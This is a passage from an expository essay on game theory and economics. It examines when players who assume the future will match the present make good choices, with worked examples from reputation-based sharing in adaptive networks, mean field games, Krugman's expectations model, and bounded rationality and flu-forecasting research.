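| δ = 0.9, r = 0.95 | 3.22 | 6.44 | 32.2 |
| δ = 0.5, r = 0.95 | 21 | 42 | 210 |
| δ = 0.99, r = 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.04 | 10.2 |

If r is 0, the score records the partner's last action and χ equals 1/δ. For a partner in good standing, the rule is b/c > 1/δ, or δ > c/b, which is the grim trigger condition with a strict inequality. A larger r delays the reward for sharing, and an impatient agent heavily discounts delayed rewards.

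The derivation compares only sharing forever with refusing forever, but looking at a single act of sharing gives the same threshold. One act raises s by 1 − r next period, and the gain then shrinks by a factor of r each period, so the act is worth θb·δ(1 − r)/(1 − δr) in total. The threshold is where this value equals the cost c. With δ = 0.99, r = 0.95 and θ = 1, the value is about 0.83b. Whether an act is worth more than c doesn't depend on what the agent does at other times, so a plan that alternates between sharing and refusing can't do better than the best constant plan.

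The floor on scores weakens this result slightly. An agent whose score is already 0.1 can't lower it further by refusing to share. If its partner's score is also 0.1, sharing forever benefits the agent only when b/c exceeds about 13.4, and sharing once benefits it only when b/c exceeds about 58. Under the rule, the agent still shares when b/c is 12.

### What the agents still get wrong

The agents also still assume that they will meet the same partner in every period, but the network pairs them at random, and a score earned with one neighbour matters only when the two meet again. If they meet with probability p in each period, scores change only at those meetings, so the correct threshold uses the same formula with δ replaced by the expected discount on the next meeting, pδ/(1 − δ(1 − p)). If 20 agents are all equally likely to meet, p is 1/19 and χ rises from 1.20 to about 4.8. With five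 equally likely neighbours it is about 2.0. As in the earlier matching example, assuming a fixed partner makes agents more willing to share than their own interest justifies.

The shrinking benefit has the same effect, since the partner's help arrives after b has fallen, and so does the way agents estimate b. An agent doesn't know how good its partner's estimate is until it arrives, so Yu and colleagues have it assume the most favourable case, in which the partner's error exactly cancels its own. In the example above, the agent would put b at 0.8 when the true value is 0.4. Fixing the estimate also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the lasting gain from receiving a good estimate today and starting from a better position tomorrow. Yu and colleagues don't measure the net effect of these errors.

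A more serious difficulty is that the agent believes each refusal makes its partner a little less likely to share, but a partner who follows the same rule shares with certainty as long as b/c exceeds χ/θ and stops when it doesn't. With b/c = 4, δ = 0.99 and r = 0.95, the partner goes on sharing until the other agent's score falls to about 0.30. An agent with a perfect score could refuse 23 times in a row and still receive an estimate at the next meeting. After that, sharing at about three meetings in ten would keep its score near the boundary. The rule is a best response to the agent's belief, but not to another agent using the rule, so two agents who understood each other would not both follow it. Yu and colleagues say they are interested in whether the network's errors stay bounded, not in equilibrium.

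Other researchers have tried different ways of getting agents to share. Ntemos, Kalouptsidis and Kolokotronis treat the same estimation problem as a stochastic game with both selfish and malicious agents. Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value in each situation, and a voting scheme determines whom to trust. Yu's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Learning over Adaptive Networks* (2017), supplements the reputation score by letting agents choose whom to form a cluster with before they exchange estimates.

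### How the rule performs

Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often agents share in the long run. An agent shares only if its estimated benefit times θ exceeds cχ, and θ is at most 1. The estimated benefit is at most a constant times the agent's squared error, which has a bounded average in the long run. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds some level is at most its average divided by that level, so the probability of sharing is at most c°/c, where the constant c° doesn't depend on c.

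If c° were 0.02, agents would share at most 20 per cent of the time at c = 0.1, and at most 2 per cent of the time at c = 1. In both cases an agent's expected cost of sharing would be at most 0.02 per meeting. In a network whose agents always share, this cost rises in proportion to c. Yu and colleagues conclude that when the cost of sharing is high enough, selfish agents with reputation scores have a lower total cost than obedient agents who always share.

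That is true, but it is weak evidence for the scores, because a network in which nobody shares would also beat the obedient one when the cost of sharing is high. The bound is only an upper limit on the sharing rate, so a rate of zero satisfies it. The better test is whether the scores lead to sharing when the cost is low.

Yu and colleagues simulated 20 agents estimating ten numbers, with δ = 0.99, r = 0.95, a floor of 0.1 and perfect initial scores. They compared the reputation rule with never sharing and with always sharing. The rule's long-run total cost matched that of always sharing when the cost of sharing was very low, and that of never sharing when it was very high. In between, the rule did somewhat worse than the better of these two policies. This range ran from about 0.01 to 0.1 if agents knew their own errors accurately, and from about 0.0001 to 0.1 if they had to estimate their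 errors from the data. The range was probably wider in the second case because, when the benefit of sharing is close to its cost, a noisy estimate of the benefit often leads an agent to make the wrong choice.

The 2013 simulation used ten agents and a cost of 0.1 over 400 periods. Sharing made the estimates improve faster at first, then began to fade at around period 100 as the benefit fell, which is what an efficient rule would produce. Yu and colleagues also found that agents shared more when r was larger, although a larger r raises χ. Across the values they tried (0.1, 0.5 and 0.7), χ rises only from 1.01 to 1.03. But a single refusal takes a perfect score down to r, so the ratio needed to win back a partner's sharing is about 10 when r is 0.1 and about 1.5 when r is 0.7. A larger r makes the score slower to change and therefore more forgiving, which seems to have mattered much more in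 this range than the small rise in χ.

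## Why the assumption makes changing games solvable

Holding future parameters fixed let Yu and colleagues reduce an infinite discounted sum to a choice about one period. Each meeting involved only two agents, so the original problem was not enormous. The assumption simplifies the problem far more when many players interact at once and each has its own state.

### Counting the plans

Suppose twenty firms each make a product at one of ten quality levels, and a firm's profit depends on its own level and on how many rivals are at each level. If we treat the firms as interchangeable, the number of ways to spread them over the levels is

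29! / (20! · 9!) = 10,015,005.

A foresighted firm needs a plan for every one of these arrangements, because any of them might occur. The plan also depends on the firm's own level, which raises the number of cases to 69,069,000. Evaluating a plan takes a lot of computation too. If each firm can rise one level, fall one level or stay put, up to 3²⁰ combinations of moves, about 3.5 billion, can follow a single arrangement. With forty firms, the number of arrangements rises to about two billion.

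Now suppose the firm assumes that its rivals will stay where they are. Only its own level can change, so it has ten cases to consider. It calculates its profit at each level given the rivals' current positions, solves a ten-state planning problem and takes the first step. After the rivals move, it solves a new ten-state problem. Over a hundred periods it considers a thousand cases, even with forty firms.

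The firm also avoids the circular problem described earlier, in which each player's plan depends on the others' plans. To do so, it must hold its opponents fixed as well as the environment. Firms that expected demand and costs to stay the same but still reasoned about each other's prices would have to find an equilibrium at every date.

### How hard equilibrium is to compute

Kearns and colleagues give a method for solving a game with a known last period. It starts in that period, finding an equilibrium of the stage game in each state and recording what it is worth to each player. It then steps back one period, adds those values to the payoffs, and repeats. The running time grows exponentially with the number of players and with the square of the number of states, which for ten million states is a hundred trillion. In a game with no last period, repeating the backward step may never converge.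 Shapley proved that it does when two players have exactly opposed interests, but Kearns and colleagues give a counterexample for other payoffs.

*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. Another such point must exist because the network is finite, but following the path to it may take an impractical number of steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has a fast method for any of them.

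This result alone doesn't show that change makes games harder to solve. A stochastic game with one state and a discount factor of zero is a one-shot game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is already PPAD-complete.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker kind of solution than a Nash equilibrium. A shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Computers can find these equilibria quickly in one-shot games, but *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that they are hard to find, even approximately, in two-player discounted stochastic games if the recommendations may depend only on the current state. (For the weaker of the paper's two versions of the concept, the proof relies on an unproved conjecture.) In that line of proofs, players took turns controlling the state, which forced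 every coarse correlated equilibrium to be a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty might have come from the turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the difficulty does not depend on turn-taking, since the problem is still PPAD-complete when one player alone controls the state and each player has only two actions.

If the recommendations can depend on the date as well as the state, the problem becomes easy again because backward induction works. According to the survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), players can learn such an equilibrium in a reasonable time, though they need a common source of random signals to carry it out.

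These results concern worst cases, and many particular games are easy. But the theorems measure running time relative to the length of a full list of the states, which is already ten million entries in the twenty-firm game. A player who holds both the environment and the opponents fixed avoids both difficulties, because it only has to solve a one-person planning problem, for which fast methods have existed for decades.

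### When prices depend on everyone's wealth

Economists meet the same difficulty in models of whole economies. They usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's forecasts agree with what the model implies. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2025) argues that economists should drop this assumption for price forecasts in models where households differ in income and wealth.

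Moll's example is someone who wants to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage. In the model, the interest rate depends on how much everyone saves, and how much people save depends on what they own. So the borrower must forecast the wealth of the whole population. In symbols, the wage at date t is

wₜ = w*(Gₜ, zₜ),

where z is the economy's productivity and G is the joint distribution of income and wealth. No household cares about G for its own sake, but G determines prices, so it enters every household's plan as a state. A distribution over a continuous range has infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the "Master equation", and economists have nicknamed it the "Monster equation".

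Moll concludes that these models take so much computation to solve that economists can hardly use them to study financial crises, where large shocks and the distribution of wealth both matter. Moll also finds it implausible that households solve the equation if specialists with the best computers struggle with it. Yet early advocates such as Robert Lucas valued rational expectations partly for making models easy to compute.

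In a 1971 passage that Moll quotes, Lucas and Edward Prescott complained that simple forecasting rules produce errors that are "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible." An example is the market John Muth used to introduce rational expectations, in which producers must decide how much to make one period ahead. Suppose that prices and quantities are measured as deviations from normal, that buyers demand −2p at price p, and that producers supply an amount equal to the price they expect. The price is then minus one half of the expected price. If producers expect the last price to recur and it was 8 above normal, the next prices are −4, 2, −1 and so on, so every forecast has the wrong sign. A producer could notice this without knowing anything about the distribution of wealth.

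So the case against rational expectations is much stronger for Moll's borrower than for Muth's producers, but it doesn't favor any particular replacement. Moll wants people in models to forecast prices directly, in a way that keeps the model tractable, agrees with the evidence on expectations, and lets beliefs respond when the economy's rules change. Assuming that people expect today's price to last easily meets the first requirement. It does poorly on the third, because people revise the price they expect whenever today's price moves but never revise their way of forecasting. Moll's candidates include statistical learning from past prices, reinforcement learning, and beliefs taken from surveys.

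### Replacing the players with a crowd

There is another way to shrink the problem without giving up foresight. In the mid-2000s, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and separately Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, introduced *mean field games*, which replace a large number of players with a population distribution. Each player is too small to affect the distribution, and individual accidents average out, so the population follows one definite path. A player needs a best response to that path, and not a plan for every arrangement. (If shocks hit everyone at once, the path is no longer definite and the Monster equation returns.)

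Suppose people move about in a space where being at place x costs F(x, m) per unit of time when the crowd is m, and moving costs half the square of one's speed. Write u(x, t) for the lowest total cost that a player at x can expect from date t onwards. The standard system is

−∂u/∂t − σΔu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m), solved backwards from the last date,

∂m/∂t − σΔm − div(m∇u) = 0, solved forwards from the first date.

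The first equation gives the value of each place, and the second describes how the crowd moves. People head down the slope of u at a speed equal to its steepness, and σ measures random jostling. The equations are awkward to solve together because a place's value on Tuesday depends on the crowd on Wednesday, which in turn depends on what people thought places were worth on Tuesday.

Mouzouni (2018), in *On Quasi-Stationary Mean Field Games Models*, gives the players the fixed-parameter assumption instead, with the crowd as the thing they hold fixed. The second equation is unchanged, and the first becomes

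λ(t) − σΔu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m(t)), solved afresh at each date.

The time derivative is gone, and the new term λ(t) is the average cost per unit of time that players would expect in the long run if the crowd stayed as it is today. Today's crowd now determines u, which determines where people go and therefore what the crowd is a moment later, so the whole system runs forwards in time.

Mouzouni proves that, as a result, the forward system has exactly one solution without the *monotonicity* condition usually used to guarantee uniqueness in the standard system. That condition roughly means that people prefer places with fewer others. Suppose two solutions start from the same crowd. A small difference between the crowds can cause only a proportionately small difference in people's plans, so the gap between the crowds can grow no faster than in proportion to its own size. Since the gap starts at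 zero, it stays at zero.

Mouzouni also derives the system as the limit of a game with N players as N grows, but the proof gives little comfort about moderate numbers. One of its error bounds falls only as N to the power −1/(d + 8), where d is the number of dimensions. On a plane, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many players. (It is an upper limit, and the real error may shrink much faster.)

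Mouzouni shows that the crowd approaches the equilibrium of fully rational players exponentially fast if it starts close enough to that equilibrium, people dislike crowding, the cost of moving is quadratic as above, and the amount of random movement that players expect equals the actual amount. He believed that convergence holds more widely but left the general case open, and it still appears to be open. Later work on the system by Fabio Camilli and co-authors studies whether solutions exist and are unique.

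Uniqueness depends on more than solving the equations in one time direction. Camilli, Marchi and Mendico (2024), in *A note on first order quasi-stationary Mean Field Games*, remove the random jostling from people's movement. Several different valuations can then fit the same crowd, and a slight change in the crowd can make people's plans jump. They prove that a solution exists under restrictive assumptions, which cover, for example, a space where one place always has the lowest cost wherever the crowd goes, but they can't guarantee that the solution is unique. Camilli and Marchi (2023), in *On quasi-stationary Mean Field Games of Controls*, let each person's costs depend on what others are doing now as well as where they are. This brings back the circularity within a single instant, because my best speed depends on yours and yours on mine. They prove that the solution is unique if this influence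 is weak enough.

*Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (2026) studies the foresighted system in games whose equilibria can be found by minimising the costs of an imaginary central planner. It proves that any distribution the population settles towards must be a stationary equilibrium, without assuming monotonicity or that the population starts near an equilibrium. In this class of games, the long-run theory of this harder system now covers cases that Mouzouni's theorem does not.

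The forward system differs from the *best reply strategy*, another easily computed substitute for a mean field game. Barker, Degond and Wolfram (2019), in *Comparing the Best Reply Strategy and Mean Field Games*, explain that the best reply strategy results from shrinking the players' time horizon to zero or making their discount rate infinite. Players then move down the slope of the present cost F and ignore the future, whereas Mouzouni's players take the whole future into account but assume that the crowd will not move.

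The difference appears even when players' costs don't depend on the crowd. Suppose that being at distance x from a town centre costs 2x². Solving the equations above gives an optimal speed towards the centre of 2x, which both foresighted players and Mouzouni's choose. Best-reply players move at the slope of the present cost, 4x. This halves their variance around the centre, from σ/2 to σ/4, but the extra cost of moving outweighs the benefit of being closer. At a cost of x²/2, the two speeds happen to coincide. The best reply strategy can therefore settle into a different steady state from the mean field game it approximates, while Mouzouni's system has the same steady state as fully rational players, provided that its players expect the right amount of random noise.

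### Two phone providers

Neumann (2020), in *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games*, applies the same idea to games with a finite list of states and actions. In one example, customers choose between two mobile phone providers and prefer the one with more users. If the providers' market shares are m₁ and m₂, their customers get utility ln(m₁) and ln(m₂) per unit of time, so the providers are otherwise equal. (Neumann adjusts the formula for tiny shares to keep it finite.) A customer who is trying to switch loses utility c = 1 per unit of time and succeeds at rate b = 0.55. Customers who aren't trying still change provider by accident at rate ε = 0.05. The discount rate is β = 0.05.

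A customer of provider 1 who thinks the shares will last can decide as follows. The other provider is better by ln(m₂/m₁) per unit of time. That advantage fades through discounting and through accidental switches in either direction, so in total it is worth

W = ln(m₂/m₁) / (β + 2ε) = ln(m₂/m₁) / 0.15.

Trying to switch raises the rate of switching by b − ε = 0.5, so it is worthwhile when 0.5 · W > 1, or W > 2, which requires ln(m₂/m₁) > 0.3. Provider 1's customers therefore try to leave when its share is below 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 43 per cent. By symmetry, provider 2's customers try to leave when provider 1's share is above about 57 per cent.

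| Provider 1's share | Who tries to switch | Change in the share per unit of time | Share it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 43% | Provider 1's customers | 0.05 − 0.6m₁ | 8.3% |
| 43% to 57% | Nobody | 0.05 − 0.1m₁ | 50% |
| Above 57% | Provider 2's customers | 0.55 − 0.6m₁ | 91.7% |

A provider that starts with 42 per cent falls to about 8 per cent, and one that starts with 44 per cent recovers to 50. At exactly the threshold, customers are indifferent, so the share can rise, fall or stay the same. Neumann's process allows for this by specifying a set of possible directions instead of one. Any other starting share leads to only one outcome.

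Neumann proves that the resting points of the process are exactly the stationary equilibria of the game. She also proves that, under fairly mild conditions on how people move between states, a population that starts near an equilibrium where one strategy is strictly best converges to it exponentially fast. All three shares in the last column qualify. Convergence from every starting point is harder to prove, and she does so only for games with two relevant strategies, under some further conditions.

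She defends the assumption as "the only sensible prediction an agent can compute in this setting", since in general nobody can compute the best strategy against a population that keeps changing. That seems too strong for this example. A customer who has watched a provider shrink from 42 to 35 per cent can predict that it will keep shrinking, and the foresighted problem isn't hard to solve here.

Suppose that the providers start with equal shares, and every customer of provider 1 expects all the others to try to leave. If they do, its share after time t will be 1/12 + (5/12)e^(−0.6t), which falls below 30 per cent in a little over one unit of time. For a customer who foresees this, being with provider 2 is worth more by

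W = ∫ e^(−0.65t) · [ln(m₂/m₁) + 1] dt ≈ 3.0, over all t from 0 onwards.

The rate 0.65 is β + b + ε, and the 1 is the switching cost that a customer of provider 2 doesn't have to pay. Since 3.0 is more than 2, each customer does best to leave, and the expectation comes true. If they all expect everyone to stay, W is 0 and everyone stays. Provider 1 can still collapse in this way if it starts with 70 per cent of the market, because W is then about 2.25, but not if it starts with more than about 77 per cent. Between roughly 23 and 77 per cent, either provider can end up dominant if enough people expect it, whereas the process with fixed shares gives a single answer at every share but two.

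### Expectations that make themselves true

Krugman (1991), in *History versus Expectations*, asks when an economy's outcome depends on where it starts and when it depends on what people believe. His economy has two industries. In the first, a worker always earns 1. In the second, the wage rises with the number of workers there, L, and equals 1 when L = L*. There is one equilibrium with everyone in the first industry and another with everyone in the second. Economists since Alfred Marshall had usually assumed that workers drift towards whichever industry pays more *now*. Everyone then ends up in the second industry if L starts above L*, and in the first if L starts below it, so the outcome depends on where the economy starts.

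The working-paper version, *History vs. Expectations* (1989), points out an inconsistency in this story. Workers must be moving slowly because moving is costly, which makes it an investment. They should therefore care about future wages, which depend on where everyone else goes. The fixed-parameter assumption removes part of the inconsistency, because workers do care about the future but expect today's wages to last. Marshall's conclusion still holds under this assumption. If r is the interest rate and k is the rise in the wage for each extra worker, workers value a move at k(L − L*)/r, the sign of which depends only on whether L is above or below L* today.

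Krugman then gives the workers correct foresight and lets them move at a speed γ times the value of moving. The two equations are

dL/dt = γq and dq/dt = rq − k(L − L*),

where q is the value of being in the second industry. Whether beliefs can matter turns out to depend on whether solutions near L* swing around it or move steadily away. They swing if

r² < 4kγ.

When r² is smaller than 4kγ, there is a range of starting points, which Krugman calls the overlap, from which the economy can go to either extreme, depending on what people expect. When r² is larger than 4kγ, there is no overlap, and the starting point determines where the economy ends up, as Marshall supposed. So expectations don't affect the outcome if people discount the future heavily enough, if each worker's wage depends little enough on other workers' choices, or if adjustment is slow enough.

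With r = 0.1 and k = 1, the dividing line is γ = 0.0025. At γ = 0.002, foresighted workers take the economy to the same place as workers who expect current wages to last, but they get there sooner because they see that the wage gap will widen. Near L*, the economy's distance from L* grows at about 2.8 per cent per period with foresighted workers and 2 per cent with the others. At γ = 0.01, there is an overlap. Workers who expect current wages to last still produce one outcome from each starting point, but from starting points in the overlap, foresighted workers might produce another.

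Krugman's condition therefore helps to show where a unique prediction comes from. Above the dividing line in r², the situation has only one outcome, and the assumption just makes it easier to find. Below the line, at starting points in the overlap, several outcomes are possible, and the prediction is unique only because the assumption rules out belief in all but one. Mouzouni's theorem calls for the same caution because it does not require the monotonicity condition. The cases that condition excludes include those where people want to be where others are, which are the cases where self-fulfilling expectations arise.

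The difference matters for policy. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that a poor country might industrialise if its firms could all be persuaded that the others would invest. In a model whose players expect the present to last, no announcement can persuade them of this, so the government itself has to move enough workers or money to get past L*.

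## Does bounded rationality justify the assumption?

An assumption can make a game easy to solve and still be false. Modellers who hold future parameters fixed therefore usually add that real players can't see far ahead, and they cite Herbert Simon, who named the "principle of bounded rationality" in 1957, or the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Set out in full, much as it appears in the network model of Yu and colleagues, the argument is:

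1. Players cannot compute the future of a changing game.
2. So they forecast that nothing will change.
3. They then choose the best possible plan given that forecast.
4. Everyone knows that everyone does this.

Simon and Gigerenzer give good reasons to think that players cannot compute the future. But this limitation does not imply that players will forecast no change, or that those who do will then find the best plan.

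### What Simon and Gigerenzer proposed

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to describe how people choose when their information and powers of calculation are limited. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations that economic theory requires of them. Those calculations can be far too long, as in chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, can go about 10²⁴ ways. A player who looks only for a clearly winning line, and stops on finding one, has far less to do. Simon tried this on two positions and examined fewer than 100 lines in each.

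He later called this kind of choice *satisficing*, which means taking an option that is good enough. The standard for "good enough" is the chooser's *aspiration level*, which tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

The article doesn't support forecasting no change when it says that any model of choice has to settle which variables the chooser controls and which it "must take as fixed". By "fixed" Simon means outside the chooser's control, as the weather is for a farmer who still expects it to change. He adds that the chooser might assume the worst about these variables or work with an average.

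Simon also allows people to simplify their picture of a situation until they can handle it. This better supports the assumption, because expecting no change is a simplification. But he uses other simplifications for decisions that unfold over time. If today's choice affects later ones, he suggests adding to its immediate payoff a rough value for the position it leaves the chooser in, as chess players judge a position without playing the game out.

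His other example is someone selling a house, who must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. The best rule is to accept an offer only if it beats what the seller can expect to get by waiting. The seller must take any offer on the last day, and it will average $15,000, so the minimum on the second day should be $15,000. With that minimum, a seller who waits on the first day can expect $16,250, so that should be the first day's minimum. A seller who follows this rule gets about $16,950 on average, but has to know the probabilities of all future offers.

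Simon's seller has "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and starts with a high minimum, watches the offers, and adjusts. If this seller sets a minimum of $18,000 on the first day, $16,000 on the second, and none on the third, the average sale price is about $16,760. A seller who expects today's offer to be repeated tomorrow sees no point in waiting, takes the first offer, and gets $15,000 on average. Simon's shortcut therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the gain from perfect planning, while the no-change forecast achieves none.

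In this example, the seller would be right to hold the *probabilities* of offers fixed instead of the latest offer. But the seller would then have to know the probabilities and work backwards from the last day, which is the calculation that Simon's seller avoids.

Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten took up Simon's programme in *Bounded Rationality: The Adaptive Toolbox* (2001), an essay collection they edited. The "adaptive toolbox" is the set of simple rules, or heuristics, that people use, each of which works in some environments and fails in others. For example, managers at an airline told researchers that they treated a past customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), who include Gigerenzer, report in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that this rule misclassified 23 per cent of customers, while a standard statistical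 model misclassified 27 per cent. At an online CD retailer, the rule and the model did equally well.

Expecting no change could be one of the heuristics in Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox. But Gigerenzer studies where each heuristic works, while a modeller who makes the fixed-parameter assumption has every player use this one for every variable.

Gigerenzer also rejects what economists call *optimisation under constraints*, in which a boundedly rational person still finds the best option after allowing for the costs of gathering information and thinking. Weighing those costs as well as everything else makes the problem harder. Simon made a similar objection in 1955, pointing out that people generally don't know these costs. Both objections count against the premise that players optimise fully on their forecasts.

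### When one forecast can replace an uncertain future

A theorem that Simon published in 1956 looks like a more direct defence of forecasting first and optimising afterwards. Klein traces it, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, to US Navy-funded research on how a Pittsburgh paint factory should schedule production. Nobody knew the probabilities of future sales. Simon proved that if costs are quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of each deviation from a target, a planner can replace each unknown future quantity with its expected value and still choose the right first action. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*.

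Suppose that a factory wants its workforce to match its orders. Orders are 100 this month and will be either 60 or 100 next month, with equal chances. If the workforce is k₁ this month and k₂ next month, and next month's orders are z, the total cost is

(k₁ − 100)² + (k₂ − z)² + (k₂ − k₁)².

The last term is the cost of hiring or firing. Once the manager knows z, the best k₂ is halfway between k₁ and z, which leaves a cost of (z − k₁)²/2. Choosing k₁ to minimise the expected total then gives

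k₁ = (200 + E[z])/3 = (200 + 80)/3 ≈ 93.3.

A manager who was certain that orders would be 80 would choose the same number. The uncertainty adds 200 to the expected cost but doesn't affect the decision. A manager who expected this month's orders to last would replace E[z] with 100 and choose k₁ = 100, which raises the expected cost from 333 to 400.

So the theorem requires the best forecast, which is the current value only if the variable is as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) lists the other conditions. The payoffs must be quadratic and the equations of motion linear. The planner must know the process that generates the uncertain quantity, apart from random shocks, and must have no influence on it.

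Games often break these conditions. Sharing is a yes-or-no choice, and so was buying the fishing licence discussed earlier, where a buyer who treated the average forecast as certain bought too soon. More importantly, players influence each other's future actions, which is the reason to share in a repeated game. The theorem also assumes a planner who forecasts extremely well. Hansen and Sargent recount that it later played an important part in the development of rational expectations, the approach that models of bounded rationality were meant to replace.

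Each month, the paint factory researchers moved their previous forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure, so they didn't use the latest figure as their forecast either. One of them, Charles Holt, devised a version that also followed trends and seasons, and he recalled that such rules were quick to compute and needed very little stored data. Another, John Muth, showed in 1960 that the basic rule is the best possible if some shocks to sales are permanent, others last only one period, and there is no other pattern.

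In that case the best forecast is the same for every future month, so a planner is right to expect a constant future. But that constant is a smoothed average of past sales. If the permanent and temporary shocks have the same variance, the best weight on the latest figure is about 0.62, with the rest on the previous forecast. The latest figure should get all the weight only if there are no temporary shocks.

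### Flu forecasts and the case for the latest figure

The best evidence for forecasting no change comes from the influenza study by Katsikopoulos and colleagues. Around 2008, Google engineers began using people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were due to flu. Their model, Google Flu Trends, used 45 variables selected from 50 million search queries. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, so the engineers raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013, and Google closed the service in 2015.

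Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will equal last week's officially reported share. They also tested a regression that multiplies last week's share by one number and adds another, with both numbers re-estimated every week. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, between March 2007 and August 2015. The last column covers only the weeks for which they had the official figures as first released, before later corrections.

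| Forecast | Error with final figures | Error with first-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's share | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's share | about the same | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The first-release figures are a fairer test, because they are what a forecaster would have had at the time. The regression does slightly better there, but the simple rule still beats Google's model easily.

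Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain this by splitting a forecast's error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the systematic error of a rule that is too simple or just wrong. Variance is the error from fitting a rule to one sample of data when another sample would have given a different fit. Complex models tend to have less bias and more variance. The recency heuristic has nothing to fit, so they credit it with zero variance. They add that they can't tell how much of its advantage comes from having no variance, because Google kept its algorithm secret.

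The rule also has an advantage when a series changes suddenly. The econometrician Jennifer Castle showed that after an undetected shift in a series' average, the no-change forecast can be right on average from the next period on, while the model that was best before the shift stays biased. Suppose that a quantity averages 10, with random noise of variance 1, and that the average then jumps to 14. A forecaster who keeps predicting 10 has a mean squared error of 1 before the jump and 17 after it. The no-change forecast does very badly in the period of the jump, but its mean squared error is 2 in all other periods. It is worse in calm times because it carries forward the noise in the latest observation, so "zero variance" is not quite accurate.

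None of this is a reason to prefer a no-change forecast to every other simple forecast. Predicting a fixed long-run average is also simple, but it does not adapt at all, so Castle warns in her *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* against confusing simplicity with adaptability. Another no-change rule, which predicts that this week's flu will match that of the same week last year, had an error of 0.73 in the study, nearly four times that of the recency heuristic.

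Extending the latest trend is also about as cheap as repeating the latest figure. A forecaster needs to remember one more number and do one subtraction. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested this in their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, using the formula

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before).

With a = 0 this is the recency heuristic, and with a = 1 it extends the whole trend. Setting a to 0.44, the value that fitted the data from before the test period, reduced the average error only slightly. For values of a from 0 to 1, the error ranged from 0.172 to 0.198 points, with the recency heuristic at or very near the top of the range. So ignoring the trend raised the error by at most about 15 per cent compared with the best value of a. The recency heuristic did better than extending the whole trend when errors were measured as a percentage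 of the true figure.

This is a fair answer to the objection for flu one week ahead. But the fixed-parameter assumption uses the same forecast for every future week. If a player's discount factor is 0.9 a week, 81 per cent of the total weight in its plan falls on periods more than one week away, which the study does not cover. In the German and Polish COVID-19 forecasts, the better simple rule one week ahead was usually the worse one two weeks ahead. And a player who in December expects December's flu rate to last forever will be badly wrong by summer, even if the same rule predicts next week well.

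Katsikopoulos and colleagues expect simple rules to do well where conditions change quickly and unpredictably, and complex models to do well where conditions are stable. They cite a comparison in which simple rules predicted interest rates better than economists did, but government spending worse. On this account, forecasting no change is sensible for some variables, and a modeller has to show that the variables in a given game are of that kind.

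### Poor forecasters who never make a mistake in planning

In *Learning to Optimize*, Evans and McGough (2015) criticize macroeconomic models in which people forecast with crude rules but solve infinitely long planning problems perfectly. They call this a "discontinuity in sophistication". It is odd to assume that people who can't predict next year's interest rate can work out the ideal savings plan for every year to come.

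The seriousness of the complaint depends on what the player still has to solve after making its forecast. In the network model of Yu and colleagues, an agent only has to compare two costs for a single period, which is easy. In Mouzouni's model of a moving crowd, each person has to solve a differential equation again at every moment. The two models make the same assumption about forecasts but require very different planning ability.

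Evans and McGough propose limiting both abilities. Their decision-maker treats every choice as a trade-off between today and "the future", and forecasts only how much one more unit of, say, savings will be worth tomorrow. After choosing, the decision-maker uses that forecast to update an estimate of what a unit is worth today. Evans and McGough prove that in a broad class of problems with quadratic payoffs and linear equations, these decisions converge to the best ones. Their approach resembles Simon's suggestion to put a value on the position that a choice leads to. Their result also shows that a modeller need not assume perfect planning, at least in problems with a single decision-maker and a stable environment.

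Replacing the perfect planner can change the result of a game. Take the sharing game with b = 2 and c = 1, where both players now share and get 1 each. A player who holds the other's action fixed and optimises will refuse, because 2 is more than 1. A satisficing player with an aspiration level of 1 holds the same things fixed but is content and doesn't consider refusing. If aspirations then creep up to 1.5, one player will try refusing, the other will drop to −1 and soon refuse too, and both will end up with 0. Simon's ideas can therefore lead to sharing or to refusal in this game, depending on how fast aspirations rise.

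Thomas Sargent, who worked on models of this sort for years, saw this sensitivity as a general weakness. QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, a lecture based on his 1993 book, lists the choices a modeller must make after giving up full rationality. The modeller has to decide whether people know their own profit functions or must learn them, and whether they know how to solve planning problems or proceed by trial and error. Sargent complained that modellers make these choices case by case, often with their preferred outcome in mind.

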